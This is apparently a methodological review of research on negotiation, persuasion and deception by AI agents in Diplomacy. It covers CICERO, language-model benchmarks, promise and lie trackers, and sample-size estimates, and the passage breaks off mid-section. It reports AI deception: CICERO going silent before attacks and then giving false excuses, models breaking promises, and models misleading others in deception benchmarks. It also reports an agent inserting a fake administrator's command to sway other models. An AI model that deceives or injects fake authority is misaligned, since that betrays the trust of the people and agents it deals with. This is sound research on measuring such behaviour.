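CICERO's lead over people averages 2.7 centers across the seven countries, but only 1.3 without Austria and Turkey. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people keep up with CICERO in countries that need careful coordination of fleets and armies, such as Italy, and fall behind in simpler ones, such as Austria. But Austria starts between Italy, Russia and Turkey, so CICERO might have done well there by talking its neighbors out of an attack. The averages for single countries also come from few games, with people playing England only five times.

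None of the 24 games included a silent CICERO, so they can't show which of these explanations is right. CICERO wins against people, and its messages have little effect on copies of itself. Concluding that it beats people through tactics requires assuming that its messages affect people just as little. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned another five to ten games in which CICERO could tell its human opponents only about moves, which would test this assumption more directly.

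Researchers measured how well CICERO persuaded people. Before each negotiation, players entered the orders they planned to give, and the researchers counted an attempt at persuasion as successful when a player switched to a move that someone had suggested. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and CICERO succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts. Both made an attempt in about 8% of their messages.

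CICERO was clearly less persuasive than people per attempt, but it may have influenced people about as much over a whole game because it wrote about twice as many messages per seat. Multiplying the published rates by the number of messages suggests that CICERO changed a person's orders about 60 times over the 24 games, and that people changed each other's about 40 times. That is roughly 0.6 successes per seat for both, although each person had one fewer human to talk to than CICERO did.

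People may also have rejected CICERO's proposals because they distrusted it. They judged 14.4% of its messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet by the researchers' automatic count, CICERO broke a commitment in only 0.76% of its messages to people, about half the rate between people. In the survey afterwards, 52% disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, compared with 31% for other players in general.

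It is not entirely clear how well people could recognize CICERO. Players guessed which of their opponents were bots, and the researchers graded the guesses with an F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many bots a player caught with how often the player was right to call someone a bot. The average rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end. But most opponents were bots, so in a game with three humans, a player who called everyone a bot would score 0.80, if the score treats bots as the thing to find. Players who had met CICERO before did better than newcomers, so people probably did recognize it to some extent, but part of the rise may only mean that they became more willing to call an opponent a bot.

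### What an expert player remembers

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised researchers, including a more favorable account of CICERO's diplomacy. In it, Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop CICERO, recalls how it took advantage of the negotiation phase.

When CICERO planned to attack a player or do something else the player would dislike, it usually stopped sending them messages. Any message consistent with the plan would have revealed it, so CICERO's filter blocked such messages.

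If CICERO still planned to work with the player, it often began the next turn by apologizing and claiming that it would have changed its orders if it had seen their message in time. Zijlstra assumes that it learned this from human games, where players often make such excuses after going silent. He remembers the excuse working surprisingly well, provided CICERO didn't repeat it to the same player. The player often forgave the move and continued to cooperate, and CICERO kept its gains.

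Wongkamjan and colleagues' measures would mostly miss an advantage of this kind. A player who sends no message makes no promise that it could break. An apology can't count as persuasion because it suggests no move, but it may save an alliance that provides support for years afterwards.

But this account relies on the memory of one person, Zijlstra, who worked on the program. Striking successes are easier to remember than apologies that people ignored, and he doesn't say how often the excuse failed. The excuse would probably also work less well on players who expected a bot than it did in the hurried, anonymous games of the 2022 league.

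The two accounts are compatible. CICERO may have won mostly through its orders while preserving a few alliances with people by staying silent or making excuses. Games among copies of CICERO would be unlikely to show that effect. Wongkamjan and colleagues' work is the better guide to how much the messages mattered because it is quantitative, but Zijlstra's testimony is a good reason to repeat the experiment with human opponents before concluding that the messages did almost nothing.

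### Negotiation without words

Zijlstra also played against Diplodocus, the no-press program which later won a tournament that included human players. In one game, he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of his home centers, which most players would treat as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported his units in place. Because the support had no tactical purpose, he took it as an offer of friendship. When he began to cooperate and left himself a little open, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

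In other games, Diplodocus played Germany with fleets instead of the usual armies. This left its border with France weak, but most French players didn't attack, because they thought a naval Germany was no threat to them.

A program can win trust, or lull a neighbor, through its orders alone, so no-press play isn't a pure test of tactics. Comparing the same players with and without press shows only what words add to the signals players already send with their units.

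### Whether friendship held o3 back

Duffy and colleagues made one such comparison with OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2, both from mid-2025 and several generations behind the models of late 2026. They had the highest scores in the benchmark, but the other powers regarded o3 much more warmly than Kimi-K2, even when o3 had grown large. Duffy and colleagues wondered whether o3's friendships held it back by making it reluctant to take its allies' territory, so they reran the benchmark without press.

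| | o3's lead in game score | p-value | Standard error (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With press | 0.65 | 0.79 | 2.4 |
| Without press | 3.1 | 0.021 | 1.3 |
| Change in the lead | 2.45 | 0.37 | 2.7 |

The claim is about how o3's lead changes when press is added, so that change needs to be tested. The first two rows appear to support the claim, since o3 has a clear lead without press that chance would seldom produce, and almost no lead with press.

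The published p-values are enough for a rough test. A p-value of 0.021 means that the lead is about 2.4 times its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, so the standard error is 3.1 / 2.4, or about 1.3. A p-value of 0.79 means that the lead is only 0.27 times its standard error, which is therefore 0.65 / 0.27, or about 2.4. For two independent experiments, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares:

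√(2.4² + 1.3²) ≈ 2.7

The change of 2.45 points is smaller than its standard error. If press had no effect on o3's lead, a change at least this large would occur more than a third of the time. The data are consistent with anything from press shrinking the lead by about 8 points to press increasing it by about 3. These games don't establish Duffy and colleagues' hypothesis, though it may be right.

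Even a reliable change in o3's lead over Kimi-K2 wouldn't show which model's performance had changed. Duffy and colleagues report the lead in the no-press games but not the two scores behind it. Perhaps o3 did equally well in both versions, and Kimi-K2 did better with press because its threats worked on Devstral-Small. In that case, o3's friendships would not explain the smaller lead.

Removing the messages also shortens the prompt, and Duffy and colleagues found that models write better orders when the prompt is shorter. The shorter prompt could therefore affect both models and all six opponents in ways unrelated to negotiation.

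To test more directly how o3 treats its friends, researchers could save positions in which it could take a center from a power it calls an ally, then replay them with the label changed to "Neutral" and the friendly history removed. If o3 attacked much more often in the changed version, friendship would be a likely reason for its restraint.

### Messages lost in translation

Mohammed and colleagues varied the quality of the messages while keeping the players the same. Seven copies of Gemma 4 31B played Welfare Diplomacy, the version that rewards players for owning centers without keeping units. England, Italy, Russia and Turkey wrote in English, while Germany, France and Austria wrote in German, French or Arabic. One of five translation models translated messages between the two groups and could distort them, but Gemma always planned and ordered the moves.

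Players had done better with real messages than with silence or random messages, but the quality of the translation made little difference to their welfare. For Arabic, the translators' scores on an automatic quality measure ranged from 55 to 80, and welfare stayed fairly steady across that range. The number of failed orders and contested provinces varied more, but was only weakly related to the quality score.

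Certain errors seem to have affected the games more than general clumsiness did. Translators turned "disarmament" into its opposite 46 times, and games with more of these errors had more failed orders and more contested provinces. Games with more garbled abbreviations, such as the short names of provinces, also had more failed orders. Translators also added phrases like "here is the translation" more than 2,000 times, which badly hurt their quality scores but had no clear connection with how the games went. Players apparently needed to know what the others would do and where, and could ignore most of the rest.

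The evidence for this is weak. The correlations between these errors and game results are about 0.3, so the errors account for roughly 10% of the variation. Each combination of language and translator had only five games, and Mohammed and colleagues warn that the correlations don't show cause and effect. In German, coordination was even better with translation than without it. Mohammed and colleagues think translation may have helped by making the messages more formal, although the correlation with formality was too weak to rule out chance.

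Random messages worked about as well as real ones for CICERO but worse for Gemma. One likely reason is that all seven copies of Gemma could talk, while only three of the seven copies of CICERO could. Another is that the welfare game lets everyone gain from the same agreement, whereas in ordinary Diplomacy seven equally good negotiators can't all gain from talking.

The translation experiment therefore shows that a group can benefit from messages its members understand, but not whether one player can get ahead of the others by negotiating better.

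### One order engine for every seat

The cleanest way to measure negotiating skill separately is to make every player equally good at choosing orders. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition did this with older programs in 2017 and 2018. *Agent Madoff* (2019), which describes one entry, explains that competitors wrote only a negotiator, while the same tactical program, D-Brane, chose everyone's moves.

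The negotiators exchanged formal proposals instead of English. A power could commit a unit to a particular order in a particular phase, or several powers could agree to stay out of certain provinces. D-Brane always kept these deals.

According to *The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy*, the organizers' account of the two competitions, none of the programs entered did significantly better than a non-negotiating player of equal tactical skill.

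Negotiation can help a program play better. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind agents that could agree on joint plans and did better than agents that couldn't. But agents that broke their agreements could take advantage of the others, unless the others were inclined to punish them. A competition in which the software enforces every deal can't test how agents handle broken agreements.

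Duffy and colleagues' persuasion test isolated negotiation differently. Turkey faced its six enemies on the same board every time, so its tactical skill couldn't affect the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were best at improving the other powers' attitudes, while GPT-4.1-mini achieved little unless it used a fake administrator's command. But the test measured only the labels the other powers gave Turkey, and a power that changes Turkey's label from "Enemy" to "Unfriendly" may still attack it on the next move.

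A full game with language models could combine the strengths of these tests:

- One program, or order engine, chooses the moves for all seven powers.
- The language model being tested handles all the messages for its power. At the end of each negotiation, it tells the engine what it expects the other powers to do and which of its own promises it means to keep.
- Each model plays every country equally often, because the country alone can be worth 2.8 centers.
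- The researchers repeat the games with a silent negotiator in the tested model's seat, and again with one that sends random messages.

Suppose a model playing France persuades England to promise support for an attack on Munich. The model tells the engine to expect that support, and the engine orders the attack. If England keeps its promise, France gains a center it couldn't have taken alone, but if England was lying, the attack fails and France wastes a turn. The score would reflect both how well the model persuades others and how well it judges whom to trust.

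The average difference in centers between the model and the silent negotiator would measure the value of the model's diplomacy. The games with random messages would show how much of that value came from the content of the messages. If o3 and Kimi-K2 both used this engine, any real difference between their scores would have to come from their messages and their judgment of other players, because neither would choose moves by itself.

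It is hard to decide how much the engine should trust the negotiator. If it mostly ignores the negotiator's messages, even an excellent negotiator will look useless. If it follows every instruction, a negotiator could dictate moves by claiming to have promised them, and the test would measure tactics again. Researchers could run the games at several levels of trust and check whether the same negotiators do best at each level. The engine would also have to plan several turns ahead. Otherwise, it might attack an ally for a quick gain and ruin a partnership the negotiator had built over several game years.

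## Measuring promises, lies and persuasion

Even a test that could isolate how much a model gains from diplomacy wouldn't show whether the gains came from reliable promises or from lies. The difference is hard to measure because a player can mislead a partner without saying anything false, and can break a promise without meaning to. Anyone who reports how often a model betrays its allies has to decide which of these cases to count.

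### One exchange over Sweden

Wongkamjan and colleagues needed definitions that a program could apply to thousands of messages, so they based two of them on orders:

- A player breaks a commitment if it says it will take an action and that action is missing from its final orders. Agreeing to someone else's proposal counts as saying it.
- A player persuades another if the recipient's final orders include an action the player suggested, and the recipient's plan before the talks did not.

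Suppose Germany has a fleet in the Skagerrak, England has one in Norway, and England suggests that Germany sail to Sweden with English support. Germany agrees. The result depends on what Germany planned beforehand and what it finally orders.

| Germany's plan before the talks | Germany's final order | Did Germany break a commitment? | Did England persuade Germany? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea | Sweden | No | Yes |
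| Sweden | Sweden | No | No |
| North Sea | Norway | Yes | No |
| North Sea | Denmark | Yes | No |

In the third row, Germany attacks the fleet that was going to help it. If Germany already intended this when it agreed, it lied, because it said something it knew to be false in order to deceive England. In the fourth row, Germany may have agreed sincerely, then noticed a French threat to Denmark and gone to defend it without telling England. This change of plan counts as a broken commitment, just as the attack does.

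Wongkamjan and colleagues accept this and even call the silent change of plan deception, because England still acts on a false belief and may waste a support order. Calling it deception makes sense for measuring whether England can rely on Germany, but it is a poor measure of whether Germany is dishonest.

Deception is broader than lying. Germany could encourage England to expect a move to Sweden without agreeing to one. Wongkamjan and colleagues left this kind of deception to future work, because measuring it would require knowing what the other player believed before and after the conversation. A lie also doesn't have to break a commitment. If Germany attacks Norway and then claims to have typed the wrong order, the excuse is a separate lie about something that has already happened.

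Under this definition of persuasion, the wrong player can get credit. England gets credit even if Germany chose Sweden because France also suggested it, or because Germany reconsidered on its own.

### From English to orders

Before a program can apply these definitions, it has to identify the action a message refers to. Wongkamjan and colleagues used Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which represents a sentence as a graph of linked concepts. If England tells Germany "I will support you there", the graph should show England supporting a German move, but the program still has to work out which unit will help and where "there" is.

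Annotators wrote graphs for 8,878 passages from human games. About half contained no plan for the game, and only 598 stated a plan in full. The rest left out details such as the type or location of a unit, or agreed to a proposal without repeating it.

The researchers used these graphs to train a parser and scored it on SMATCH, which measures how closely its graphs match the annotators' (100 is a perfect match). Training on Diplomacy messages raised its score from 22.8 to 61.9, and further changes raised it to 66.6. Most of the remaining gain came from giving the parser each message's sender and recipient and replacing pronouns and abbreviations with full names.

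A score of 66.6 allows for many errors, and one wrong province can make a kept promise look broken. In a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the broken commitments the program reported were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. So for every 100 broken commitments it reports, there are about 72 real ones, of which it found 51 and missed 21. It did better on persuasion, where 81% of the cases it reported were real and it found 72% of the real ones.

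The comparison between CICERO and people assumes that the parser is equally accurate for both, but CICERO's messages stick more closely to moves and may be easier to parse. The program also looks back only one message and can't detect a broken alliance. In one game, Italy agreed to work with Turkey against Austria and then deceived Turkey. Italy hadn't named a specific move, so the program had nothing to compare with its orders.

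### Players who marked their own lies

The most reliable way to find out whether a message is a lie is to ask its sender. For a dataset published in 2020, Denis Peskov and colleagues had the players of twelve games mark whether each message they sent contained a lie. In one exchange, Russia told Turkey that it would move its army from Ukraine to Galicia and asked for support. Turkey said it didn't mind, but Russia had marked its own message as a lie.

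In *Should I Trust You?* (2025), Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues counted 842 lies among the dataset's 17,289 messages, or about 4.9%. They classed only 286 as deceptive moves. A few dozen others feigned loyalty, made false excuses or withheld information, and more than half of the lies fell into a general "other" category. A program that compares promises with orders would probably miss most of these lies, however good its parser.

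People also marked their own lies in the 24 games with CICERO. Wongkamjan and colleagues report lies to CICERO as 3.7% of messages and lies to other people as 0.6%, but both figures are shares of all the messages people sent. As shares of the messages sent to each kind of recipient, the figures are 5.3% and 2.0%. People therefore lied to CICERO less than three times as often as they lied to each other, rather than the six times that the reported figures suggest.

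However, the program found broken commitments in a smaller share of people's messages to CICERO (1.2%) than of their messages to each other (1.5%). Whether people treated CICERO worse than they treated each other therefore depends on the measure.

People were also poor at spotting lies. They suspected 162 messages from other people, but only five of those were among the 45 that the senders had marked as lies. A random selection of 162 messages would have included about three of the lies.

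### Offers that are too good to be true

The 2025 study also describes CTRL-D, a program that looks for suspicious offers. It uses the part of CICERO that estimates how well a player will do if everyone gives a particular set of orders. Suppose Germany wants to check England's offer of support into Sweden. CTRL-D calculates three numbers, shown here with invented values:

- Bait is what Germany gains by accepting if England keeps its word. If Germany's position is worth 0.20 in Sweden and 0.15 under its original plan, the bait is 0.05.
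- Switch is what Germany loses if it accepts and England betrays it. If the betrayal leaves Germany with 0.08, the switch is 0.12.
- Edge is what England gains when Germany accepts and England follows its own plan instead. If that is worth 0.18 to England, compared with 0.14 if Germany had refused, the edge is 0.04.

A small neural network combines these numbers with the wording of the message. The researchers tested it on 1,000 human messages, 80 of them lies, and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that judged the same messages directly.

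| Method | Messages flagged | Lies caught | Share of flags that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 455 | About 44 | About 10% |

Flagging 455 messages at random would have caught about 36 lies, so Llama 3.1 8B was barely better than guessing. It tended to treat any difference between a message and the orders CICERO predicted as a sign of lying, although a player often has several reasonable moves. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and a current one would probably do better, but its failure is a good reason to check any language-model judge before trusting its counts.

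When CTRL-D flags a lie, it is usually right, but it missed 61 of the 80 lies. For 41 of those, the parser found no proposal for CTRL-D to evaluate. Its one false alarm was an offer that Germany made to Russia and kept, although Germany could have gained from breaking it. CTRL-D seems to detect an incentive to lie, which a player may not act on.

In a second test, on Meta's larger archive of games, human reviewers compared the messages CTRL-D had flagged with the orders that followed and confirmed 73% of the flags.

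### Counting models' broken promises

Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four models from mid-2025, several generations behind the models of late 2026. Each played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read France's messages, picked out the promises and sorted them into four types:

- Defense promises, such as non-aggression pacts and offers of protection.
- Neutrality promises, to stay out of a conflict.
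- Offense promises, to join an attack.
- Support promises, to back another power's units or its diplomatic position.

If there were several possible promises, the researchers used the one the judge was most confident about. A second copy of GPT-4o then compared that promise with France's next orders and decided whether France had kept it.

The average betrayal rate ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. The table shows the published rates for each type of promise. The last three columns combine these rates, weighted by how often each model made each type. Gemini's combined figure differs slightly from its published average, probably because the published one is an average over games.

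| Model | Defense | Neutrality | Offense | Support | All types | Without support | Defense and neutrality only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51% | 49% | 36% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | 46% | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% | 44% | 38% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 34% | 27% | 13% |

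These rates can't be compared with the 1.5% figure for people, which is a share of all messages, including the many that contain no promise.

### Treachery or incompetence

Every model broke most of its support and offense promises but kept most of its defense and neutrality promises. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood the strategic disadvantage of keeping each promise and broke the ones that would limit their freedom most.

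A simpler explanation is that France can usually keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but has to write a correct order to keep a promise of support. The judge's instructions treat a failure to act as a possible betrayal. A model that ordered every unit to hold would therefore keep all its neutrality promises and break all its support promises, without any strategy. Many models in this harness held more than half their units, and the order prompt didn't list support orders for other powers' units.

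Counting support promises could change how reliable a model looks relative to others. They made up 35% of Mistral-Small's promises, compared with 8% of Kimi-K2's. Mistral-Small looks slightly less reliable than Qwen3 when they are included, but excluding them lowers its rate of broken promises from 46% to 30% and makes it look clearly more reliable than Qwen3.

Several other rules could also inflate the rates:

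- The judge counts phrases like "Let's" and "We should" as promises. If France proposes a joint attack and England refuses, France's sensible decision not to attack alone may count as a betrayal.
- The judge also counts conditional promises. Its instructions for deciding whether France kept a promise refer only to France's actions, so it may not know whether the other power met the condition.
- Keeping the promise with the highest confidence can mean keeping one that a later message replaced.
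- The judge checks only the next set of orders, so it may count a promise about next year as broken today.

The judge can label a betrayal as opportunistic, strategic, chaotic or made under pressure, but it has no label for an honest mistake.

Duffy and colleagues checked the judge's reliability on 50 messages by running GPT-4o at three temperatures, a setting that controls how much its answers vary. The three runs agreed 84% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.5. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced 68% agreement, as would happen if about four in five messages received the same label. The check shows only that GPT-4o moderately agrees with itself. It would not detect an error repeated in all three runs, such as consistently mistaking a proposal for a promise.

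Kimi-K2 still has the highest rate and Gemini the lowest when only defense and neutrality promises count. A model can't easily break a promise not to attack by writing an invalid order, so incompetence is a less plausible explanation for the gap between these two. The other two models' rates are too close to rank with only eight games each.

### A correction for honest mistakes

A better tracker would count a promise only if it named an action, the other player had accepted it, any condition had been met and no later message had replaced it. It would also check the model's original answer, before the harness turned any unusable order into a hold. If France tried to order the promised support but misspelled a province, the tracker would record a failed attempt.

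Researchers could then measure how often the model makes mistakes when it has no reason to betray anyone. They would save positions in which it had promised support, tell it to keep the promise, and count how often it still failed to give the right order. If that error rate is e and the observed rate of broken promises is b, the share of promises the model deliberately broke is roughly:

(b − e) / (1 − e)

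For example, Kimi-K2 broke 71.8% of its support promises. If it failed to write the right order 40% of the time when told to, it deliberately broke about 53% of its promises. If it failed 60% of the time, the estimate is about 30%. The formula assumes that the model makes mistakes equally often whether or not it is trying to keep a promise.

*DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark with 1,532 test cases from professional settings, takes a similar approach. It pairs a neutral version of each task with one that gives the model a reason to deceive. Honest mistakes should appear in both versions, so an increase in the second is better evidence of deception. Nine leading models deceived more when given a reason to. In Diplomacy, the neutral version could be a position in which the model gains nothing by breaking its promise.

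Each model's private notes on whether it intends to keep its agreements would also help identify lies. If a model writes that it will support England and then gives a different order, it has probably made a mistake or changed its plan. If it writes that it will break its agreement with England and then does so, that is much stronger evidence of a lie. The notes can still be wrong or incomplete, so they should only supplement the orders.

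### Judges from different families

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger judging method in a simpler game. Four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it, and an agent that enters the fourth loses a point. One agent knows which room to avoid, and nobody tells it to deceive the others.

Three judge models from different companies label what each message says, without being told who has the secret or how the game ended. Fixed rules then combine each judge's labels with the recorded moves to classify the run, and the majority classification is final. All three judges' labels led to the same classification in 346 of 392 runs. Human annotators who checked 24 runs agreed with the final classification 85% of the time on average.

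This division of work would suit Diplomacy. The judges would decide only what a message promised, and ordinary software would compare that promise with the orders.

The eight models tested dated from mid-2026, so they are much closer to current models than those in the Diplomacy study. The informed agent behaved deceptively in 6% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and in 100% with Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. But Casey and colleagues count withholding information as deception. Claude Opus 5 suggested the bad room to another agent in 90% of its runs. In 69% of its runs, Grok 4.6 instead kept quiet or went along with a plan that sent someone else there. Grok's deception rate would be much lower if deception required a false statement. A count of broken commitments could miss both kinds of behavior, because neither requires a promise about the agent's own move.

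### Winning over six enemies

Duffy and colleagues' persuasion study, in which Turkey tried to win over six hostile powers, also compared different methods. The researchers assigned Turkey a method, ran 20 trials of each method, and repeated the experiment with different models as Turkey. Mistral-Small always played the other six powers.

Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. In a sixth condition, Turkey inserted a fake administrator's command into its messages.

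The reported success rates are hard to reconcile. The discussion gives 31% for the fake command and 11% for lies, but the caption of the results figure describes the command's success rate as similar to that of the best ordinary method. Both could be true if apologies worked nearly three times as often as lies, but the text describes apologies and lies as similarly successful. Perhaps the percentages refer to the size of the shifts in attitude, since the caption gives the command more than double the effect on that measure. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the percentages.

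Mistral-Small may also be unusually easy to persuade with an apology, and another model might respond better to reason. The listed conditions don't include ordinary negotiation without an assigned method, so it's unclear how often the other powers would have softened anyway.

### Eight tactics

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* studies how players try to persuade each other. Wenkai Li and colleagues labeled messages for eight tactics, several of which can appear in one message: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, giving reasons, building rapport, apologizing, complimenting, reassuring and sharing personal thoughts.

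Three of the researchers labeled 128 messages as a standard for testing possible judges. Their agreement with each other averaged 0.678 on Gwet's AC1, a measure like kappa that is more stable when some labels are rare. The best judge was Qwen3-8B, given both instructions and examples. On average, language models agreed with the researchers moderately well, and better than crowd workers did. The models were most reliable on apologies and compliments and least reliable on personal thoughts.

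Qwen3-8B then labeled the messages from 4,000 human games on webDiplomacy. All eight tactics were associated with gaining more supply centers in the same game year. The correlations ranged from 0.13 for personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves, so each tactic on its own accounts for about 2% to 6% of the variation in gains.

Some of that association comes from how much players write, because a player who sends more messages tends to use more of every tactic. When Li and colleagues also accounted for message length, discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with larger gains. Apologies and compliments had almost no association with gains, while giving reasons, reassuring, sharing information and sharing personal thoughts were associated with smaller gains.

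Even the positive results don't show that talking helped players win centers. A player about to capture Munich has a good reason to discuss moves and ask for support, so the opportunity may prompt the message. A growing power also has more units to discuss, and more players may want to talk to it. Committed players probably write more and plan better. Winners did send more messages than losers with the same number of centers, at least in the middle of the game, but that comparison doesn't account for skill. Researchers could test rapport directly by replaying the same position with and without a friendly opening in the message, then checking whether the recipient's orders change.

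Li and colleagues also had three open-weight models reply to messages from 1,000 human negotiations. The models' mix of tactics differed clearly from people's, and all three offered less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts than people did. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human pattern. A version of Llama 3 8B trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from it.

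The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 18,420 turns of human dialogue from phases in which a player had gained centers. This moved the models' tactics slightly closer to people's, with a reported improvement on one measure of distance of 2.2% for the Llama model and 0.7% for Magistral. Their word choice didn't consistently become more human, and the language both models used to show credibility and commitment became less so.

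The fine-tuning data has the same problem as the correlations, because a message sent before a gain may not have contributed to it. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the fine-tuned models won more games or persuaded more players.

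## How many games are needed and whether results can be repeated

Most comparisons of language models in Diplomacy use eight to twenty games per model, but two games between the same seven models can end very differently. A second set of games might therefore change a ranking or a rate of broken promises, and the published figures are enough to estimate by how much.

### Where the variation comes from

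The table lists the sources of variation in rough order of how much they affect a 20-game average. The order is uncertain because the evidence comes from different programs and scoring rules.

| Source | Evidence of its size | How the benchmark handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | SearchBot scored 49% against one program and 1% against another | Always six copies of Devstral-Small |
| Prompt | A longer prompt raised Qwen3's game score by 5.5 points, in a small test | Same baseline prompts for every model |
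| Country | France was worth 2.8 centers more than Russia to CICERO | Always France |
| Chance | About 7.7 points in one game, or 1.7 in an average of 20 | 20 games per model |
| Model version, provider and timeouts | Not measured | Dated versions for only some models |

Playing more games reduces only the effect of chance. Keeping the country, opponents and prompt the same makes it easier to compare models, but if o3 plays every game as France, another thousand games wouldn't show how well it plays Turkey.

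Timeouts could make results harder to repeat. A model's speed depends partly on the provider's hardware and load, so the same model could miss the 30-second limit more often, and play worse, when the provider is busy.

### The published ranking

In the benchmark, Duffy and colleagues had each model play France in 20 games. Players had three rounds of negotiation before each set of moves, and games ran no later than 1925. The models date from mid-2025 and are several generations behind those of late 2026. The last column is an estimate based on the published figures.

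| Model | Average game score | Estimated standard deviation of one game |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 7.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 6.2 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 4.8 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 3.0 |
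| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 2.3 |

Duffy and colleagues don't define the ±, but they report a p-value of 0.79 for o3's lead of 0.65 points over Kimi-K2. Each possible meaning of the ± implies a different p-value for that lead:

- If it is the standard deviation of single games, p would be about 0.55.
- If it is the standard error of the average, p would be about 0.89.
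- If it is half the width of a 95% confidence interval, p would be about 0.79.

The ± is therefore almost certainly half the width of a 95% confidence interval, so multiplying it by √20 and dividing by 1.96 gives the standard deviation of a single game.

The top six models' scores are too close to rank them reliably. o3 is 3.1 points ahead of Llama 3.3 70B in sixth place, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. All six are clearly ahead of the bottom five, with Qwen3-235B in between. Searching the table for smaller differences would be a mistake, because 12 models make 66 pairs, and about three of those would probably differ at the usual 5% threshold even if all the models were equally good.

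Stronger models also have more variable scores. A weak model that survives until 1925 with three to five centers scores 28 to 30 every time, while a strong one may finish with 12 centers in one game and win early in the next. A solo win in 1910 scores 58 points, and surviving with 12 centers scores 37. Swapping one result for the other in a single game would change a 20-game average by about one point, more than o3's lead over Kimi-K2.

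If o3 really is 0.65 points better than Kimi-K2, it would finish ahead in only about 60% of repeats with 20 games each.

### How many games would be enough

The p-value also allows a sample-size calculation. It implies a standard deviation of about 7.7 points per game for o3 and Kimi-K2 together. The number of games each model needs is approximately:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

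The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a difference of 2 points:

2 × 2.8² × 7.7² / 2² ≈ 230 games per model

Duffy and colleagues report that benchmarking o3 cost $250, or $12.50 per game. The table uses that price to calculate the cost of detecting differences of several sizes. The game counts and totals are estimates that don't appear in their work.

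| True difference in game score | Games per model | Cost for o3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 37 | $460 |
| 2 points | 230 | $2,900 |
| 1 point | 930 | $11,600 |
| 0.65 points | 2,200 | $27,500 |

With 20 games each, two models whose scores vary this much must differ by about 6.8 points for there to be an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than the 5.8-point gap between first and seventh place.

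Weak models are cheaper to compare. Mistral-Small costs about $0.75 per game, and its scores vary so little that about 25 games per model would distinguish it from a similar model that scores 2 points higher.

Removing the messages also seems to make the scores less variable. Assuming 20 games per model, o3's 3.1-point lead in the no-press games (p = 0.021) implies a standard deviation of only about 4.1. With that standard deviation, about 65 games per model would be enough to detect a 2-point difference. Negotiation may be a large source of randomness, which would make negotiating skill harder to measure.

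Duffy and colleagues suggest playing more games or continuing past 1925 to separate the models better. Longer games would give a strong model more time to pull ahead, but the effects of early luck would also have more time to grow, so longer games may not help.

Testing all seven countries needn't take many more games than testing France alone. Each model could play every country 33 times, for a total of 231 games, and researchers could compare the models country by country before averaging the differences. If scores varied about as much for the other countries as for France, the comparison would be as precise as one with 230 games as France, and the result would apply to all seven countries.

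Shared starting positions can also reduce the number of games needed. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), a study of whether language models can predict how a situation will change, tests its agents on 200 saved Diplomacy positions, or 500 in one experiment. An agent always plays the same country in a given position. DipNet, the older no-press program, plays all the other countries and always picks its most likely orders, so it responds to the same position in the same way.

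With this design, researchers can compare two agents position by position, so an easy position helps both equally. If half the variation in scores came from the starting position, about 115 shared positions would replace 230 separate games per model. But DipNet can't negotiate, so a full-press version would need a language model as the opponent, preferably one that researchers can download and run themselves.

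### Why messages aren't separate trials

A single game produces hundreds of messages, but they share a history, so they should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence. If France and England fall out in 1903, that one event may lead to ten years of broken promises.

Suppose a model makes 50 promises in each of eight games and breaks 35% of the 400. If the promises were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 40%. If promises from the same game have a correlation of just 0.1, the number of independent promises they are worth is:

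400 / (1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1) ≈ 68

The interval then runs from about 24% to 46%. These numbers are invented, but Duffy and colleagues did use eight games per model to measure broken promises.

Researchers can avoid this mistake by resampling whole games:

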